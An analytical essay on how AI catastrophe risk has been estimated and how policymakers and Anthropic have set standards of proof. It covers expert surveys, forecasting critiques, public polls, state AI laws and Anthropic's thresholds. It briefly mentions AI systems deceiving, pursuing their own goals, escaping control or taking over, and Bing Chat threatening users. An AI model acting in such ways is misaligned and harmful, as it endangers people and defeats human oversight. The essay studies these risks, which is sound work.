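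The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they thought it would get by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new precautions specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

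Assuming business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI with abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm, and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With mitigations, both fell to about 12%. Environmental harm, power centralization, and inequality and unemployment also stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

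### Why this isn't a 10% chance of extinction

Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable intangible damage, such as a global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one in every 8,300 people worldwide, and Covid-19 killed several times that many.

The financial limit is even easier to reach. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes one panellist who called the question "severely flawed". If 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, the loss would count as "substantial", the middle of the five levels, even if everyone else gained. By the same arithmetic, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which counts as a catastrophe on this scale. The researchers originally set the limit at $10 billion but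 raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year.

Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments that asked about 800 million deaths, instead of one million, got estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Different people answered, but the gap shows how much the estimates depend on the size of the harm in the question.

Adding up the risks would also be wrong. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the same event could easily count under several headings, as when someone uses an AI with dangerous capabilities to build a weapon. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The researchers didn't ask the experts for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

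The definition of "catastrophic" is easily separated from the probabilities. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own web page, lists the 18 risks as its first takeaway and defines "catastrophic" only further down. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the definition straight away, but describes the probabilities as "a very real risk" of an international catastrophe.

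### Earlier surveys and their successors

The best-known figures for extinction come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's 2023 survey. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading venues, and 2,778 answered. The median answer for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

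Critics suspected that researchers worried about AI risk were more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that people who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median estimate of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also means that much of the evidence is the first reaction of people who had hardly considered the question.

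The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more considered answers. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Some participants were experts in a particular risk, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

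The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP answers from May and June 2026, and defines a disaster as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause such a disaster by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at most tasks. A much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, got a median forecast of 62% by 2050.

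| Survey | Who answered | Harm | Time limit and condition | Answer (median unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | other AI researchers | the same, from losing control of AI | none | 10% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | extinction | by 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | superforecasters | extinction | by 2100 | 0.38% |
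| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | death of over 10% of humanity | by 2030, rapid progress | 1% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | death of over 10% of humanity | by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | death of over 10% of humanity | by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | by 2050 | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | experts on dangerous capabilities | a million deaths, $100 billion or similar | by 2030, no new precautions | 21.5% (mean) |

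Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. Language models are trained on human writing, including articles about these surveys, so their 10% is hardly an independent estimate.

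### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, so a difference in wording probably explains one odd result in the table. Researchers whose question mentioned loss of control gave a median of 10%, twice the median for the general question about extinction from AI. But loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

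The format of a question also affects the answers. The tournament's organisers told one group that the chance of being killed by lightning is 1 in 300,000, and asked them for odds in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that anyone who means 0.0001% would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that nobody seems to have replicated the result. That's a reasonable defence of its own survey, but the experiment suggests that some people have no stable opinion to measure.

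Opponents can look closer together or further apart depending on the time limit and the harm specified in the question. In another Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent weeks discussing it. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Asked whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptical group gave 30%.

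Individual estimates of p(doom) vary in the same ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 46% for the AI researcher Paul Christiano. This was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate for an AI takeover was 22%. During the controversy of September 2026, Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists both alongside Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate and includes the conditions.

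Even the people who run a survey can misread its question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. An expert might see a 10% chance that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" and a 90% chance that 16% will. They would answer 23%, although they think rapid progress has only a 10% chance. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained. The mistake also matters for risk estimates, because combining LEAP's 2% and 10% into a single figure requires the probability of rapid progress.

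Finally, survey results depend on who answers. Before the Harvard book event, the audience's median answer was about 50% on a question that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted from the AI Impacts survey, where the median was 5%. Much of that gap surely comes from who attended. Choosing respondents by expertise doesn't resolve the problem either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. This could mean that they underestimate the danger, or that people mostly study those ideas if they are already worried.

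### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these estimates. When a government restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, it owes them a justification. If the justification is a probability, someone must be able to explain where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can explain this for the probability of extinction from AI.

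Car insurers get their probabilities from past accidents. People always have to choose which past cases to use, but for car accidents the choice changes the estimate by perhaps 20%. For AI, people have tried basing estimates on animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these cases about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

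A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can work out how often large ones hit the Earth from how often small ones do, and physics gives a rough idea of the damage. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

Forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero. Their written reasons were much like other people's speculation about superintelligence.

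A good record at predicting elections doesn't show that a forecaster can predict human extinction, and a record is weak evidence of skill at predicting rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If they answered different sets of questions, about events of every probability, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of them was better. Combining many forecasts doesn't help if the forecasters share a bias.

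They also expect the bias to be upwards. People often go into AI research because they think AI will change the world, and people who are worried about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. A common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% when the event happens, so a forecaster who is considering a wide range of probabilities has a reason to report one near the top.

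Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss why estimates might be too low. They say the burden of proof is on advocates of restrictions, because those advocates use high estimates to justify them. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They have no objection to people forecasting nearer-term developments, such as AI's effect on jobs.

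### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, complained that they had listed only the upward biases, dismissed direct arguments about what AI will do, and treated an unknowable risk as if it were very low. If nobody knows how big the risk is, he asked, why choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" rather than policies that help even if it is high?

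He is right that the second doesn't follow from the first. Suppose a restriction is justified if the risk is above 1%, and the evidence supports a range from 0.01% to 10%. The unreliability of the estimates doesn't settle whether the true risk is above or below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a state should leave people free when it can't justify restricting them. That is a choice of default, and they deserve credit for making it openly. But the same reasoning would apply if the true risk were 50%, so they need a further argument that people should be left free even then. They also go beyond this default when they write that restrictions are "likely to increase" existential risk, which is itself a forecast about AI extinction with no past cases to support it.

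Molly Hickman, who had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and then joined Metaculus, defended forecasts of unique events more generally. She argued that words such as "negligible" are vaguer than numbers, and that people can combine, update and score numerical forecasts. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by January 28 and 70% by February 11, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on February 24. Hickman thinks people who keep getting short-term questions about AI right probably understand it better, so their views on the larger risk deserve more weight.

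A later check supports part of this. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so scoring is possible. But the experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. The two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI had differed by a factor of eight, and their records gave no basis for choosing between those estimates. This also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust the superforecasters over the experts, if anyone.

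Forecasts can also be combined, but the result depends on the method. If one person says 0.01% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 0.3%. Metaculus can test which method works best for forecasts of wars and elections, but no one can run that test for forecasts of extinction.

But Narayanan and Kapoor overstate how hard it is to measure skill at forecasting rare events. Their example requires a hundred million forecasts mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of them about rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. That is a lot, but it could be done with questions about earthquakes, bank failures and plane crashes. Their better point is that skill at forecasting such events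 might not carry over to AI.

The charge that people report inflated probabilities is also weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks there's a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10% should report about 1.1%. This is much higher than the figure they think most likely, but it's the correct one to compare with an action threshold. It also gets the best expected score under the scoring rule, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote.

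### Is there a correct probability at all?

A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't find a single correct probability of AI catastrophe. New observations of an asteroid eventually bring all reasonable people to the same estimate of its chance of impact. But a theory that AI will lead to doom and a theory that it will be safe both predict that the world would look much as it does now. The likelihood ratio between the two theories is therefore close to 1, and people keep the credences they began with.

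Some evidence moves people's estimates of AI risk further apart. If an AI finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than we can control them, and another that the scare will make governments act in time. Defining the disaster is also a problem, because nobody can confirm that a loss of humanity's potential is permanent without waiting forever.

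This explains much of the disagreement in the surveys, but the essay goes too far in claiming that a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't change anyone's mind. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone in each decade, as a theory might hold, humanity would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years alongside it. Surviving that long would be overwhelming evidence against the theory. The argument works only where both theories predict the same events, which may be true of the next few years.

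The essay concludes only that the evidence leaves a range of numbers, not that any number is as good as another. It proposes that opponents agree in advance on a warning sign, such as an AI illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power, and on what that sign would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 22 participants to look for questions about such signs that would be answered by 2030. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap between the two groups by about one percentage point out of twenty. Agreed signs are still worth having, but this evidence suggests they won't reduce disagreement quickly.

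### What the public fears and what it supports

Opinion polls usually ask whether people are concerned rather than what probability they assign, so someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% can both say yes. Headlines then blur the answers further. On September 16, 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The same day, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), probably describing the same poll, used "fear" instead of "see risk".

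Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, while 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. So at least 13% of respondents supported standards without being concerned about survival. They may have had other dangers in mind, because people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm one another. In International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), over 90% said it was very or somewhat important for the country to set up guardrails.

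People can worry about extinction without supporting the most drastic measures. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Concern has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of progress in AI, so politics probably explains much of the difference. None of these polls seems to have asked people for both a probability and their view of a particular measure, which would show how high the risk must be before they support acting.

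### What a survey of credences is evidence of

A survey of experts is good evidence of what experts think. Thousands of answers have shown that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, though AI Impacts notes that people often used to say nobody in the field did.

Expert surveys are much weaker evidence of how big the risk is than of what experts believe. Their weight as evidence of the risk depends on whether experts would have answered differently if the danger were smaller. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the median researcher would say 5% or more if AI were on course for catastrophe, and a 35% chance if it weren't. Someone who put the risk at 5% before seeing such a result should then raise their estimate to about 9.5%.

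The Delphi study's average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval measures uncertainty about the average opinion of such experts. The true risk could be far outside it, and asking more people wouldn't change that. Finding the best expert wouldn't be enough either. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in the forecasts, and the other half is each expert's own uncertainty.

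Few surveys include questions about how much a precaution would help, although the threshold for action depends on it. Saeri and colleagues come closest, because they had experts judge each risk with and without mitigations. For dangerous capabilities, the experts put the chance of catastrophe nearly 10 percentage points lower with mitigations. If a catastrophe did only the minimum $100 billion of damage, that reduction would be worth nearly $10 billion, and it would be worth far more if the catastrophe killed a million people. But the researchers deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so each expert may have imagined different ones. The answers suggest that experts expect some affordable precautions to work, but don't show which ones.

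## Decisions about AI: what standard was applied

Since 2024, American states and AI companies have made several decisions about AI without an estimate of the danger that everyone accepted. A governor, for example, has to sign or veto a bill even if people still disagree about the risk. The outcomes depended heavily on who had to show what, how strong their evidence had to be, and what would happen if they couldn't provide it.

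### California's veto

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the bill would have required developers to have a way to turn their models off and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. "Unreasonable" is a flexible standard that courts often use, and it is much weaker than requiring proof of safety.

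In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a bill aimed at expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous, and so give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These are arguments that the bill would do little good relative to the burden it imposed.

Newsom also argued that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he would not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". So the evidence had to be stronger than what the bill's supporters had and weaker than an actual disaster, and he didn't specify a standard within that wide range. The burden of proof was on the people who wanted the law, and by default California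 had no binding rules on catastrophic AI risk. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis. He also pointed out that companies' voluntary promises aren't enforceable.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended more disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It didn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, a law along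 those lines. Nobody had measured the risk in the meantime, so the milder measures probably mattered more to him than any new evidence about the danger.

### Three laws that leave the probability open

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same month, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

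Under these rules, a developer has to disclose and report even if the state hasn't shown that a catastrophe is probable, and it may release its model without showing that one is improbable. A legislator who puts the risk at 0.5% and one who puts it at 20% can therefore vote for the same law.

They do have to agree that a catastrophe could be very large. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose complying with such a law costs companies $20 million a year in total, and the law removes 1% of the risk. If the catastrophe did only $1 billion of damage, the law wouldn't be worth its cost even if the catastrophe were certain to happen. If it did $1 trillion of damage, the law would be worth its cost at any yearly risk above 0.2%. (This leaves out the value of what the government learns from the reports,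 which may be the larger benefit.)

The laws are also mild. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The laws leave the hardest question to the developers, because each company decides in its own framework which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, so a standard the company chose for itself can gain some legal force.

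### When Anthropic couldn't rule out a danger

Anthropic has had such a framework since 2023. It required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025 the company applied those safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, without establishing that the model could provide such help. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that "clearly ruling out" the danger had been possible for every earlier model but was not possible for this one.

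The evidence was inconclusive. In one of Anthropic's tests, people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%. That is a big difference, but the groups were small, and someone with a written plan would still have much to do to acquire a weapon.

Here anyone who wanted the lighter safeguards had to rule the danger out, and otherwise the heavier safeguards applied. Newsom had put the burden of proof on the other side a few months earlier. Both choices could be right, because they concerned different measures. Anthropic's safeguards were mainly tighter security against theft of the model and filters that blocked dangerous questions about weapons. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, the company would have wasted some money and inconvenienced some biologists.

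Anthropic didn't apply the same standard to the decision to release the model. If it had needed to rule out any serious contribution to a weapon before releasing Opus 4, it could not have released the model. It judged instead that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. That approach is reasonable if the judgment was right, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and in May 2025 no American law required anyone else to check.

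### A threshold met on expectation

Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. The concern is that each generation of models might help build the next one faster than people can make it safe. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for meeting the threshold. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that capabilities are improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than, say, more computing power.

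In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the real factor was above two. METR, the nonprofit that had tested programmers with and without AI tools, was allowed to read the private version. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

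In an earlier complaint, from May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, was milder. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

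The same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported the result of a longer investigation, in which researchers examined internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees over about 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear specifications. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. He adds that the estimated factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are handled, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

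Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be a good reason, since publishing the details could make the danger worse, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgment. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

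Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its prospectus said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what the company had observed from current models. A document dated November 9 said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

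The standard of proof mattered a lot here because the estimate was so close to the threshold of two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around METR's estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. If this is a 95% interval and the uncertainty is symmetric on a log scale, the chance that the true factor is above two is about 48%. The table shows how high the central estimate would have to be to set off the alarm under different rules, if the uncertainty stayed the same.

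| Rule for treating the threshold as met | Central estimate needed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic can't rule out a doubling (the chance is above 5%) | about 1.4 |
| A doubling is more probable than not | 2.0 |
| Anthropic is 95% sure of a doubling | about 2.8 |

The rule Anthropic used for weapons in 2025 would have triggered the alarm well before November, while a rule requiring 95% confidence still would not have triggered it. Under a rule between these two, "not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary, but it hid how close the decision was.

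It was sensible to include expectations in the threshold, because an alarm should leave time to respond, and if research starts to speed itself up, a company that waits to observe the doubling will have less time left. The weakness is that the company decides what it expects. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, had concluded from the public report on November 6 that the threshold had already been crossed, but neither she nor METR could make that official. Legal liability may have mattered too, since investors can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus, while nobody could sue it in 2025 for being too optimistic in a voluntary safety report.

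### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Newsom was one of many who appealed to evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted no new rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

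*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and argues that too high a standard can stop governments from ever getting the evidence they say they need. Companies hold much of the information and have little reason to share it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but it may still associate that group with worse things in ways that are hard to detect. A good record can also mislead, as when nine successful flights of the space shuttle Challenger encouraged engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth.

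Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is process. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce information.

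Audits can be worth funding even when the evidence doesn't yet justify a strict rule. Suppose the rule costs 10 units and halves the risk of a 200-unit loss, so it is worth adopting if the risk is above 10%. A government that puts the risk at 8% should not adopt it, and its expected loss is 16 units. But suppose the 8% is an average, with an 80% chance that the risk is really 2% and a 20% chance that it is 32%. If audits could reveal which, the government would adopt the rule only if the risk was 32%, and its expected loss would fall to 11.6 units. The audits would therefore be worth up to 4.4 units.

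That only works if audits would reveal the answer. Reports on today's models may contain little information about a system that nobody has built, and companies can fill in forms without learning anything. Casper and colleagues partly address this by proposing that courts and outsiders be able to examine the paperwork, so that a careless company looks bad beside its competitors.

They propose 15 goals for such rules, all of which a government could adopt without taking a position on how dangerous AI is:

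- a government institute that studies AI risks
- registration of advanced models
- documents describing what a model is for and how large it is
- risk assessments by the developer
- risk assessments by an independent party
- plans to reduce risks to society
- reports on a model's effects after release
- documented security measures
- documented use of computing power
- documented shutdown procedures
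- access to these documents for the public, with redactions, and for regulators in full
- courts' power to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers
- labels on AI-generated content
- protection for whistleblowers
- incident reports

By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of these goals, while Britain and the United States each met only the first. No country they looked at had given courts the power to compare documents. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted several of the other goals, at least for developers who do business there.

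Casper and colleagues mainly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others. They point out that five of the 17 had ties to AI companies that the article didn't disclose. They also find its four milestones, such as a classification of risks and research on marginal risk, too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them. But the sentence they object to says only that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues say something similar about substantive rules.

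Supporters of evidence-based policy have also come to share much of their worry. They acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used uncertainty to block action, and they want governments to help produce evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring disclosure, tracking harms afterwards and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. The two camps largely agree about mild measures but still disagree about which measures are mild. SB 1047 combined process regulation, in the form of a duty to write a safety plan, with substantive regulation, in the form of a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk.

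The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio led for a group of governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before they have enough evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary (a false alarm), and if they wait, society may be unprepared when the danger arrives (a miss). The dilemma is most severe when the only option is a single drastic measure, and much less severe when a government can start with an audit and keep the drastic measure in reserve.

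An article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, suggested a good test of whether a call for evidence is sincere. People who want policy to follow evidence should name the findings that would make them support action. Anyone who refuses may only want to prevent regulation. The article also points out that a law can take another two years to pass after a worrying finding appears, which is an argument for setting up the legal framework beforehand. California was quicker, but 15 months still passed between Newsom's veto and SB 53 taking effect.

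### What evidence the commenters bring

If companies want policy to rest on evidence, we would expect them to supply some. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in the United States, where federal agencies invite written public comments before making rules. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, used language models to extract the citations, and compared the citations across types of organisation.

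A business comment of average length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, those from government bodies 2.2 times, those from civil society groups 2.3 times and those from universities 2.4 times. The gap was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Individuals cited fewer sources than businesses did.

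Tran and colleagues conclude that this "conflicts deeply" with industry's calls for evidence-based policymaking, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. That conclusion goes further than their data. Their business category covers all kinds of firms, and they didn't check whether the firms that call for evidence are the ones that cite little. A company can also provide valuable evidence without citing anyone, for instance by describing how its own system failed. And trade associations, which usually speak for those same businesses, cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as individual firms did, so firms may be leaving the citing to them.

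The study also found that businesses didn't cite their own work significantly more often than other organisations did, which weakens the common fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material only they can produce. Of 779 commenters, just 38 accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, and these 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as businesses. But when businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed.

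Peer review would be a hard standard for anyone in this field to meet. About 42% of research citations were to preprints, which are papers posted before any journal has accepted them. A regulator who ignored preprints would lose almost half of the research that people sent in, probably including the newest work. But Tran and colleagues counted citations without judging whether a source supported the claim, and they don't know whether any of the research influenced a regulator.

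### How far the historical comparison holds

Casper and colleagues rely heavily on comparisons with tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three quotations that ask for more evidence before acting, and invite readers to guess which is about AI. The quotations, which are hard to tell apart, come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a physicist who argued against climate action in 1990, and Lofgren's letter.

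The resemblance to earlier arguments is weaker evidence than it feels, because people who were right could also use those arguments. Suppose 90% of industries with a dangerous product ask for more proof, and so do 80% of industries with a safe one. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a product is dangerous should then raise that to about 11% on hearing the request.

The situations differ in ways that affect how much proof one can reasonably ask for.

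| | Tobacco, 1950s | Climate, 1990 | Covid-19, January 2020 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already observed | thousands of deaths a year | some warming, cause unclear | dozens of confirmed cases by mid-month | scams, bias and other present harms, but no catastrophe |
| Past cases to count | thousands of patients to compare with healthy people | one planet, but long records and well-tested physics | earlier pandemics and related viruses | none for systems more capable than people |
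| Time to decide | decades, with deaths every year | decades, with delayed effects | weeks | disputed, from a few years to many decades |
| Reversibility | people can quit, but often too late | carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | travel limits can end, but a virus that has spread is hard to recall | a company can withdraw a model, but not one that others have copied or that escapes control |
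| Who gains from delay | cigarette makers | fuel producers and, for a while, their customers | travellers and businesses, briefly | AI companies, and people who benefit from faster progress |

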